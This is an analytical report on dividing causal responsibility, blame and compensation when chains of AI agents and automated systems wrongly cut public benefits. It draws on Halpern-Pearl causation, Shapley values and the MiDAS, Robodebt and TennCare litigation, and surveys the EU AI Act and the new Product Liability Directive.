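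The but-for test fails when causes overlap. Suppose an agency has three AI agents check each housing claim, and refuses the claim if at least two checks fail. Tom is eligible but fails all three. The identity agent misreads his surname, the income agent counts a loan as wages, and the address agent relies on an expired lease. Correcting any one mistake would leave two failed checks, so the agency would still refuse his claim. No mistake passes the test, and each agent's supplier could truthfully say that its own agent made no difference.

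The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation for such cases. Roughly, a mistake is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some suitable variation of what happened. If Tom had passed the address check, he would have failed exactly two checks, and correcting the income agent's mistake would then have saved his claim. The income agent's mistake is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are the other two mistakes.

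Deciding which variations to allow is difficult. Suppose a single failed check were enough for a refusal. The identity agent refuses Tom at 9.00 and closes the case, so the income agent, which would have refused him at 9.05, never receives the file. Intuitively, the identity agent's mistake caused the refusal, but it fails the but-for test because the income agent would have refused Tom anyway.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a simpler rule, under which an investigator may hold other facts as they actually were but change only the suspected cause. The income agent never actually refused Tom. If that fact is held fixed and the identity agent reads his name correctly, the claim succeeds, so the identity agent's mistake was a cause. Under this rule, no single mistake in the original example is a cause by itself, but any two of them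 form a joint cause.

Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to show that any one definition is right. What counts as a cause also depends on what the investigator includes in the model of the case. If a drunk teenager dies in a car crash, most people will blame the drinking, but a road engineer may blame the sharp bend. If a model of Maria's case contains only the three agents, the manager who set the cutoff can't count as a cause.

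### How close each mistake came to deciding the case

Each of the three agents contributed to Tom's refusal, but each mattered less than it would have if only two checks had failed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, capture this difference with a simple formula:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

A contributor's degree of responsibility can be measured as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other contributions that would have to change before this contributor's own could change the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, no other votes need to change, so each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

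When Tom fails all three checks, one other check would have to pass before the income agent's mistake became decisive, so k = 1 and each mistake has a degree of 1/2. If he passes the address check and fails the other two, k = 0 and each of those failures has a degree of 1. The address check then has a degree of 0, because it did not contribute to the refusal.

The degrees add up to 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they can't be read as shares of responsibility. They are more useful for finding weak points. Chockler and Halpern suggest applying the formula to outcomes that engineers want to protect, because a component with a degree of 1 has no backup. Suppose the matching agent correctly finds that Maria has no job. Its degree of responsibility for that result is 1, because an official who sees only a letter couldn't have caught a false match. If the agency added a reliable check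 of birth dates, the agent's degree would fall to 1/2.

Halpern calls the formula naive and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2^k, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election a degree of only 1/32. There is no obvious way to choose between them, so the exact number means little.

### Shares that add up to one

An agency can use the Shapley value to divide a fixed amount, such as the cost of repairing the chain, into shares. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. To apply it to Tom's failed checks, the agency considers every order in which they could have failed, one at a time. Each check's share is the proportion of those orders in which its failure changes the outcome from acceptance to refusal.

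If all three checks fail, there are six possible orders. The second failure always changes the outcome of the claim, and each check comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3 of the responsibility. If only two checks fail, there are two orders, and each failed check gets 1/2.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility for an AI agent's failure among its steps. Suppose a failure requires two errors. If an investigator reruns one step while keeping the other error, each step looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about 2. If the investigator reruns the other step too, that step will usually come out right, so each error seems to make almost no difference. The Shapley value gives each step 0.5. The method estimates these shares by holding different combinations of steps fixed and rerunning the rest many times, so an agency would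 need records good enough for replay.

A mathematical argument for dividing a group's blame by the Shapley value is that no other method meets the three requirements Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) propose in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. The shares should add up to the group's total, renaming people shouldn't change their shares, and anyone who contributes more to every possible subgroup should get no smaller a share.

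The requirement that shares add up is the most doubtful. The philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them. Maria's case is partly like this. Passing on only a yes or no would have been harmless if the matches had been reliable, and weak matches would have been less dangerous if the score had reached someone with time to check them.

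Shares also depend on how the investigator counts contributors. Suppose Maria lost her grant only because a supplier's agent made a false match, the agency's designer left out the score and the agency's official didn't investigate. If correcting any one of these would have saved the grant, each contributor gets 1/3, and the agency's total is 2/3. Now suppose the supplier's agent consists of a search program and a comparison program, and both had to go wrong to produce the false match. Counting them separately gives four contributors with 1/4 each, and the agency's total falls to 1/2, although the events are the same. If money depended on the shares, the parties would argue about how many contributors there were.

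Some contributors could also have done more than others to prevent the harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) considers two cars that collide on a snowy road because neither brakes. Braking would have stopped one car with a probability of 0.8 and the other with a probability of 0.4. The same arithmetic applies when two checkers both skip a case containing an error, if one would have caught it 80% of the time and the other 40%.

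Even if both had checked, the error would have got through with a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The avoidable part is therefore 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Averaging over the two orders in which they might skip their checks gives the better checker

½ × (0.60 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64,

and the other

½ × (0.20 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.60) = 0.24.

This seems right about who could have prevented more of the harm, but Mu and Najib don't claim to measure moral responsibility. The better checker may have skipped the case because a manager had assigned them 300 others that hour.

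Neither the degree of responsibility nor the Shapley share measures fault. Suppose Tom had forgotten to send any identification, and the identity agent correctly reported this. Its finding would still have a degree of 1/2 and a share of 1/3, just as if it were mistaken, even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

### Blame depends on what people knew

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should expect to have, given what they knew when they acted. This is the average of their degree of responsibility across all possible situations, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame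 of 1/10.

The official who approves ending Maria's grant does harm only if the match is wrong. If the official believes that one letter in 100 is wrong, their degree of blame for wrongly ending the grant is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. If they had seen the match's score of 0.72, their degree of blame would have been 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. A manager who accepted ten matches with that score would have expected about a 96% chance that at least one was wrong (1 − 0.72^10), assuming the errors are independent. The manager could therefore be heavily to blame for the policy while each official is only slightly to blame for a single decision.

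Under this definition, an agency could reduce blame by keeping people ignorant, which is more or less what happened at the first handoff in Maria's chain. Chockler and Halpern therefore let an investigator use what someone should have known. In their example, a doctor who prescribes a drug without learning of a well-documented danger may be greatly to blame, even without expecting any harm. The formula works with either standard, so someone else has to decide what a competent official or manager should have found out. Chockler and Halpern don't treat it as a full account of moral blame because it also omits people's intentions and the other options they had.

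### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of blaming anyone for a decision to which many officials contribute. He rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever was at the top and blaming everyone collectively. He preferred to ask what each person did and whether they could have done otherwise.

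People in large organisations often excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everybody, leaving nobody responsible. He would count an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other sufficient causes, which is close to Halpern and Pearl's idea. He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. For example, it is easier to find out who let the address agent use expired leases than to say who is responsible for "Tom's refusal".

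Thompson accepts that individuals' faults, even added together, may be much less serious than the harm they cause. A designer who left out a score and an official who worked too fast might each have made an ordinary mistake, but together those mistakes could cost hundreds of people their grants. He therefore suggests putting particular people in charge of monitoring an organisation's design and recommending changes. They should be independent and know the organisation well. These requirements can conflict, because the people who know most about an agency are often friends or former colleagues of its staff.

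Contributors have more excuses when computers are involved. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, described in 1996. Besides many hands, these are treating bugs as inevitable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. Statistical models make the excuse about bugs more plausible, because a developer can describe any mistake as part of the expected error rate. A supplier might say that Maria was simply one of the 28 in 100. But an agency that knows the error rate in advance should recognize that it needs a way to find those 28 people.

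### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the argument, manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products. But if a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, its maker can no longer predict or control what it does, and it seems unfair to blame someone for what they couldn't control. The machine can't take the blame either, so society must ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

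This argument has some force for AI agents. A supplier may test an agent carefully and still not foresee that it will misread one unusual medical report. But people can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing the particular case. Thompson holds executives responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Maria's agency couldn't have known that the matching agent would confuse her with a bakery worker, but it should have known that such confusions would be common at that cutoff.

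Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the supposed responsibility gap is either the problem of many hands or a question about whether groups can be responsible. This seems right about most public decisions. The people who choose an agent, connect it to a database and set its limits make choices that others can examine, even if nobody chose the mistake. A real gap remains when everybody took reasonable care and an agent still did something nobody could have expected, but such accidents also happen without AI.

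Ordinary people still seem to hold humans responsible when an AI contributes to harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants held developers causally responsible even when they gave the AI a leading causal role. Adding a developer to the story hardly changed how participants judged the AI, but it reduced the responsibility they assigned to the human user. These results don't show how responsibility should be shared, but they suggest that an agency could escape some public blame by drawing attention to its supplier.

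*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper about people working with swarms of robots in emergencies, distinguishes a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame, from a public accountability gap, where citizens get no explanation from public institutions. An agency can close the accountability gap even when nobody deserves blame. If Maria lost her grant through a pure accident, the agency could still find the error, explain it to her and restore the payments.

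### Can an organisation itself be responsible?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that blaming an organisation isn't always shorthand for blaming its members, because a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose three officials must end a grant if the recipient has a job and the job pays more than a set limit. One official thinks both conditions are met. Another thinks the recipient has the job but that it pays less than the limit, and the third thinks the job pays more than the limit but that the recipient has left it. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the grant ends, although two of the three officials think it should continue.

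| | Has a job? | Pays above the limit? | End the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officials vote on each condition and then apply the rule, they will end the grant, although two of the three think it should continue. List and Pettit conclude that a group which reasons consistently can have judgements of its own. If it can also recognise reasons and control what it does, it can be responsible for its decisions. Pettit also suggests that a group may be responsible for an outcome when none of its members are, which he calls the "problem of no hands".

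Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are premature. In the example, whoever chose to have the officials vote on the conditions instead of the result could have anticipated the problem. Each official also voted for at least one of the conditions that led to the decision. Both views can be partly right, because an agency can be responsible as a body while some of its members are responsible for particular choices.

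An organisation that uses AI agents may still be responsible for its decisions, even though the agents may not understand moral reasons. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* argues that a company like Boeing understands such reasons through its members, and that replacing some of them with AI agents wouldn't automatically remove that ability. But it could matter which members an agency replaces. If no human reads the cases or complaints any more, the agency may be unable to notice that it is mistreating people, even if it has plenty of thoughtful managers.

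Thompson doubts that much depends on whether organisations are moral agents. Courts and parliaments can fine or condemn them either way, and the consequences fall on people anyway. He objects only to holding organisations alone responsible, because that excuses everyone inside them equally.

### Could the AI agents themselves be responsible?

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own misleading statements to a customer. The tribunal called this a "remarkable" submission and held the airline responsible (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The law doesn't currently recognise any AI system as a legal person.

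Legislatures could make AI agents legal persons, as they did with companies. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), supporters argue that AI personhood could fill gaps in accountability and encourage responsible innovation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that autonomous agents may one day operate at scale with no responsible owner who can be found, and that a victim would then be better off if the agent itself had registered capital and responded to sanctions.

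This argument is reasonable for an agent without an owner, but a public agency runs the chain that includes Maria's matching agent. Any money the agent had to compensate her would have had to come from a person or body that a court could have ordered to pay her directly. Punishing the agent would be harder still. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that a model may run as many copies on different servers, so it is unclear which copy would be the legal person, or whose obligations would survive if two systems merged. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the question of whether every version of a machine should answer for what one of them did.

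An agency should retrain or switch off an agent that makes mistakes, but this is maintenance, and it doesn't give Maria anyone to question. An agent could produce an apology, but it could restore her grant only if the agency gave it that power. Holding current agents responsible would mostly give agencies another scapegoat. There may be a better case for holding future AI systems responsible alongside their owners if those systems have stable identities, assets and interests of their own.

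### Should the body that assembled the chain answer for all of it?

A simpler proposal is that whoever assembled the chain should explain, defend and correct its decisions, however much each component contributed to them. In Maria's case this would be the grant agency, which chose the agents, decided what passed between them and put an official at the end.

The best reason to hold the agency that assembled the chain responsible is that it can see the whole chain and change it. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss 100 fishermen who live by a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten people overfish. Each fisherman expects many others to overfish and correctly believes that his own restraint would make no difference. Individually they seem almost blameless, but together they could have saved the fish. How blameworthy the group is depends on how easily its members could have coordinated. The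 suppliers of three separate agents may find it hard to coordinate, and may not even know about one another, but the agency took on the job of coordinating them when it assembled the chain.

The proposal also doesn't require proof that the agency caused the harm. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain itself to another that can question and judge it. The accountable party may be someone who didn't directly cause the harm but can explain it or holds a relevant position. So Maria could demand a correction without first working out whether the matching agent deserves 1/3 or 1/4 of the responsibility.

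It can be fair to make an agency answer for a decision even when the decision resulted from somebody else's mistake, such as a false entry in the payroll register. The agency can answer for the decision without accepting blame for every cause of it, and it is much better placed than Maria to get the entry corrected.

If the agency always answers to the public, though, suppliers might become careless. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) favours tracing responsibility along the whole chain, including to the people whose judgement shaped the model. The two approaches are compatible if the agency answers to Maria for the whole decision and then holds its suppliers to account for their parts. Causal shares would be useful then, as long as the parties had agreed beforehand how to count contributors. Srinivasan (2026) suggests, as one option for legal liability, a similar presumption that the developer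 of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise.

Sometimes no single body assembled the chain. Two Australian agencies jointly managed the system that unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments, and AI agents may in future choose other agents while a case is in progress. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* warns that a system of many agents may have no unique end to its chain of responsibility. The end is easier to find for public decisions, because a statute usually gives the power to one office. That office should answer to the person affected, even if another body built most of the chain, and shouldn't let agents add components that nobody can later identify. The other body should still have to explain its part when a court or ombudsman asks.

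An agency might accept responsibility in general terms while nobody inside it changes anything, which is perhaps the most worrying possibility. Thompson's idea of responsibility for design would help. The agency could put a named senior official in charge of the whole chain and require them to investigate patterns of error. That official would need the power to raise the cutoff for a match, change what the agents pass to one another and stop the chain while staff check past cases. Without these powers, the official would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little power to prevent.

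## Who pays, and can suppliers or officials be made to?

An agency can accept responsibility for a whole chain of AI agents and still not pay for all the damage. Suppose a tribunal restores Maria Silva's grant after six months. The agency owes her 4,800 dollars in missed payments, at 800 dollars a month. But she also lost her flat and spent 3,000 dollars on moving and a new deposit.

The tribunal can decide whether Maria qualifies for the grant, but it usually can't award her the 3,000 dollars. Judicial review may not get her the money either. In English and Australian law, quashing a decision removes its legal effect but doesn't by itself entitle anyone to damages, so she would need a separate claim for those.

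### Routes to money

The table shows the main routes. Their details differ between countries, and not every country has all of them.

| Route | What Maria would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | She paid money because of an unlawful demand | It returns only what the agency took |
| Negligence | The agency owed her a duty of care, broke it and caused her loss | Courts are reluctant to find such a duty when a public body uses its statutory powers and the loss is purely financial |
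| Misfeasance in public office | An official knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers, and knew or didn't care that this would probably harm her | Honest mistakes don't count, even bad ones |
| Constitutional claim | The state violated her constitutional rights | Many constitutions don't mention damages |
| Data protection claim | A breach of data protection law caused her damage | She has to prove the damage as well as the breach |
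| Ad hoc scheme | She meets the scheme's conditions | The government has to create one |

Restitution suited Robodebt because the government had taken people's money, but Maria's agency never received her moving costs. Negligence fits her loss better, although the judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement doubted that the government owed recipients a duty of care. The official who spent 12 seconds on her case almost certainly didn't commit misfeasance. A manager might have committed it if they knew the matches were an unlawful basis for ending grants and used them anyway.

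In the EU, Maria's best route may be data protection law. Article 82 of the GDPR provides compensation for financial and other damage caused by a breach of the regulation. Maria could argue that the agency processed false information about her and that she lost the flat as a result. If there was a breach, the agency would be liable unless it proved that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A supplier that handles data on the agency's behalf is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or departed from the agency's lawful instructions. If both are liable, Maria can claim the full amount from either, which can then recover the other's share.

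Ad hoc schemes, such as the Dutch minimum payment of 30,000 euros, can spare people having to prove their losses. But governments usually create them after a scandal, so they are unlikely to help someone who is the only person to complain.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's courts dealt with claims against the state, its officials and its contractors after the state's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began operating in October 2013. The system, which one judge called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", applied fixed rules.

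The December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) explains how MiDAS worked. If the wages an employer reported didn't fit a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. The software, which had no means of judging intent, made a finding of deliberate fraud if the person didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also indicated that they hadn't meant to give false information.

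People had 30 days to appeal, but many didn't learn of the finding until after the deadline. MiDAS then demanded repayment with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If people didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could take money from their wages.

MiDAS could also spread income evenly over time, as Robodebt did. One notice gave Khadija Cole's wages as exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. The system calculated that it had overpaid her $362 a week for 13 weeks, or $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. (Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case doesn't show that she owed nothing.)

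The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The best-known figure for their error rate, 93%, comes from a first batch of 22,427 cases, reported in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results of the full review, which covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had been involved.

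In most of these roughly 44,000 reversals, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labelled it fraud. As a result, someone who had honestly received $1,000 too much could face a bill of $5,000. Averaging quarterly wages caused many of the other errors. Among the staff-involved cases reviewed by May 2017, the agency had used averaging in 72% of those it reversed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

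Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total. The mass review resulted partly from a lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, which the state settled by agreeing to suspend collection and re-examine its findings. The agency expected to refund more than $20.8 million.

### Damages from the state

Someone whose money is returned has still gone months without it. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It later accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned everything it had taken. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court considered whether he and others could also claim damages.

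The agency argued that people already had a remedy, because the unemployment statute let them appeal. The court disagreed by four votes to three. It held that people can claim damages when the state violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has provided a remedy that protects the right at least as well. Benefit appeals didn't meet that standard, because the plaintiffs were complaining that the state had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing, not asking for benefits.

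The court also held that the state can be liable when people acting for it violate someone's rights, even if they weren't following an official policy. The judges had human staff in mind, but the same reasoning would make it hard for an agency to avoid paying by showing that an AI agent had departed from its instructions.

Justice Viviano, dissenting, argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages. He has a point that judges who create one commit public money that legislators never approved. But under the majority's ruling, the legislature can prevent such claims by providing an adequate remedy itself.

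Other places may not follow Michigan. American state courts are split on the question, and the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) notes that the US Supreme Court had just ruled out nearly all such claims under the federal constitution.

The Michigan court had to assume the allegations were true, so it never decided whether the state had violated anyone's rights. The state settled for $20 million three months later. About 3,200 people shared the money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2024) that all of them would receive more than they had lost.

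But the agency's review had covered 49,910 people, and 9,989 had sent their details to the lawyers, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. So few qualified partly because a 2019 ruling in the same case gave people six months from the first loss of their property to bring a claim. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) confirms that the ruling reduced the number who could be paid. A deadline like this would be especially hard on people harmed by a chain of AI agents, who might need months to find out that a false match caused the harm.

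A separate $55 million settlement concerned people whom the agency had ordered to repay benefits before it dealt with their protests or appeals. A court gave the settlement preliminary approval in April 2024, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024).

### Claims against the contractors

Five people also sued three contractors and nineteen agency staff in federal court. Section 1983, a federal law, lets people claim damages from those who use state authority to violate constitutional rights. People can't use it to get damages from a state itself, so they have a reason to sue others.

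Two contractors stayed in the case until the end. FAST Enterprises built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project. Both argued that the agency was responsible because it had set the rules. FAST added that MiDAS wasn't a "person" that could violate anyone's rights. An appeals court had already answered that argument in 2019 by observing that "MiDAS did not create itself".

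In 2021, Judge David Lawson refused to dismiss the claims against either company. According to his opinion, also titled *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), CSG had helped write the specification, which required software that could decide every type of issue without staff. It had recommended spreading income when better information was missing, and had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. In CSG's favour, it had also recommended clearer questionnaires and a human examiner for the system's recommendations, but the agency had adopted neither.

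FAST had a better defence because the agency had written the rules it coded. But FAST had promised in its contract that the software would comply with state and federal law, and some witnesses said its staff had helped draft the defective forms.

Lawson reasoned that a contractor can be liable even though the agency makes the final decision, if that decision was a foreseeable result of the contractor's work. He also rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and software plainly wasn't a representative.

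A similar argument could apply to the supplier of Maria's matching agent. If the supplier sold it for checking benefit claims and knew that it passed on only a yes or no, the supplier could foresee that an agency would end grants on false matches. Suppliers of AI agents also can't argue as easily that they merely coded their customers' rules, because much of an agent's behaviour comes from a model that the supplier chose or trained. But agents can make different mistakes in different cases, so claimants would find it harder to prove what went wrong than they did with MiDAS.

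The contractors settled in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). No court issued a final ruling that they had to pay.

### Claims against officials

Lawson dismissed the claims against three officials because they had not approved or knowingly accepted the policies and forms at issue. Claims remained against Sharon Moffet-Massey, who had run the agency, and Stephen Geskey, who had run its policy unit. Geskey said his superiors had ignored his advice against the rules for finding fraud.

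In 2023 an appeals court ruled that neither had to pay. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* relied on qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. By then only four plaintiffs were left, because Lawson had dismissed the fifth's claim and refused to let the others represent everyone affected. None of the four had had ongoing benefits cut off, and the agency had sent them notices, with a right to appeal, months or years before it took any money. No earlier case clearly condemned this procedure, so the court didn't decide whether it was constitutional.

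If courts keep granting immunity without deciding whether a practice was lawful, officials who later use the same kind of system can claim that the law is still unclear. But the same court had held in 2019 that officials couldn't rely on the novelty of MiDAS if they had cut off people's current benefits without notice or a hearing, because older cases about human decisions already forbade that.

There are sensible reasons not to make officials pay personally for honest mistakes. Few officials could afford to compensate even a hundred families. An official who risked being sued for a wrong approval might refuse difficult claims, since people wrongly refused are less likely to have a lawyer. Deliberate wrongdoing is different, and proof of it can also affect what the state pays. The second Robodebt settlement, which followed an inquiry into what officials had known, provided about four times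 as much compensation as the first.

### The system Deloitte built for Tennessee

A court in Tennessee held the state responsible for a contractor's system without dividing the blame between the state and the contractor. TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. The consulting firm Deloitte designed, built and still maintains the software that decides who is eligible, and a TennCare official had the final say on its design.

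In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee describes what happened to DiJuana Davis, whose case resembles Maria's. When TennCare moved its records to the new system in 2019, it merged her family with another because both had the same case number in the old one. The system then sent requests for information to the wrong address, got no reply and ended coverage for Davis and her five children. She missed an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare couldn't tell which families it had mixed up, so it relied on them to appeal or apply again.

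The plaintiffs sued only TennCare's director, in his official capacity. The court found that programming errors and design defects had made the system overlook some of the grounds on which people could qualify for Medicaid. The National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024) reports that the court found TennCare had violated the constitution, the Medicaid Act and disability discrimination law, even though Deloitte had written the software.

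This made the case simpler to win, but the plaintiffs did not ask for damages. They wanted TennCare to restore coverage, change its procedures and tell people how to ask the state for past benefits. Davis could win all of that and still receive no compensation for the months she waited for her operation.

In January 2024, the National Health Law Program and two other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Deloitte's eligibility software in Texas. The National Health Law Program's *Health and Technology Justice Advocates File FTC Complaint against Deloitte* alleges that the company's systems have produced similar errors across the country for at least ten years, and that at least 20 states use them. Deloitte called the complaint baseless. According to Truthout's *Error-Ridden Tech Plagues US Medicaid Recipients*, a Deloitte representative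 said, "They're not Deloitte systems", and pointed out that many organisations help to run Medicaid.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between suppliers, which it calls providers, and deployers. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether it complies with the Act. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and make sure any input data under the deployer's control are suitable. Most public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

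Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if Maria's agency takes a general-purpose chatbot and instructs it to decide who qualifies for a disability grant, the agency takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then cooperate and provide the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

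Article 25 has no special rule for combining systems. An agency that connects a matching agent, an eligibility agent and a letter agent may have substantially modified one of them. It may also have created a new system and put it into service under its own name, which would make it the provider anyway. The second reading seems better for Maria's chain, because the most important fault was in a handoff that only the agency designed. The provider of a high-risk system also needs written agreements with its component suppliers, covering the information and access it needs to comply.

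These rules, like the other high-risk provisions, have been postponed to December 2027. They also don't give Maria a right to compensation. She might use a breach as evidence in a negligence claim, but whether she gets any money would depend on national law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides compensation without requiring the claimant to prove that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Even an agency that develops software for its own use can count as the manufacturer.

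The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. They would still help people harmed by AI agents, because existing tools often identify the wrong step as the cause.

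The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. According to its introductory text, purely financial loss doesn't by itself create liability. Maria's missed payments and moving costs are probably purely financial.

Someone in Davis's position might do better. If losing coverage delayed an operation and her condition got worse, she would have suffered a personal injury and could claim the resulting financial losses. Medically recognised psychological harm counts too. But the software would still have to meet the directive's definition of a defective product, which depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer could argue that nobody relies on eligibility software to keep them safe.

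A second European Commission proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap by supporting fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. The directive could have helped people recover financial losses in countries whose law already compensates them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

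### What a contract can settle

Because little legislation covers this, what an agency can recover from a supplier depends largely on their contract. The contract should specify who keeps the logs, for how long, and who can read them during an appeal. It should let the agency and independent auditors test the agent. It should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, with enough time for the agency to rerun old cases and a right to keep the previous version if the results get worse.

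An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and suppliers usually limit it. Suppose Maria's agency pays $3,000 each to 1,000 people whom a defective matching agent confused with strangers. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee of $500,000, taxpayers will pay the other $2.5 million.

The parties also need a workable test for when the indemnity applies. A clause that covers "errors caused by the agent" would invite a dispute between experts about every case. Checking a random sample of matches each month would be simpler. If the supplier promises that at most 2% of matches scored above 0.98 will be wrong, and a large sample shows that 6% are, the supplier pays an agreed amount and nobody has to reconstruct 1,000 traces.

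Maria generally can't enforce a contract between the agency and its supplier, though the contract may still help her. In Michigan, FAST's promise to comply with the law became evidence against the company. But an agency that can't replace its supplier can't easily insist on good terms. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that its ageing system and dependence on vendors had affected its ability to make necessary changes.

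### Should suppliers pay more?

Suppliers that serve many agencies may have too little reason to fix their software if each agency bears its own losses. Suppose a defect costs claimants $300,000 in each of 20 states, and a repair costs $2 million. No state would save money by funding the repair alone. A supplier that had to compensate everyone would owe $6 million, so it would fix the defect. Suppliers also know more than their customers about how their models fail. A direct claim against the supplier would also help people if the agency has immunity.

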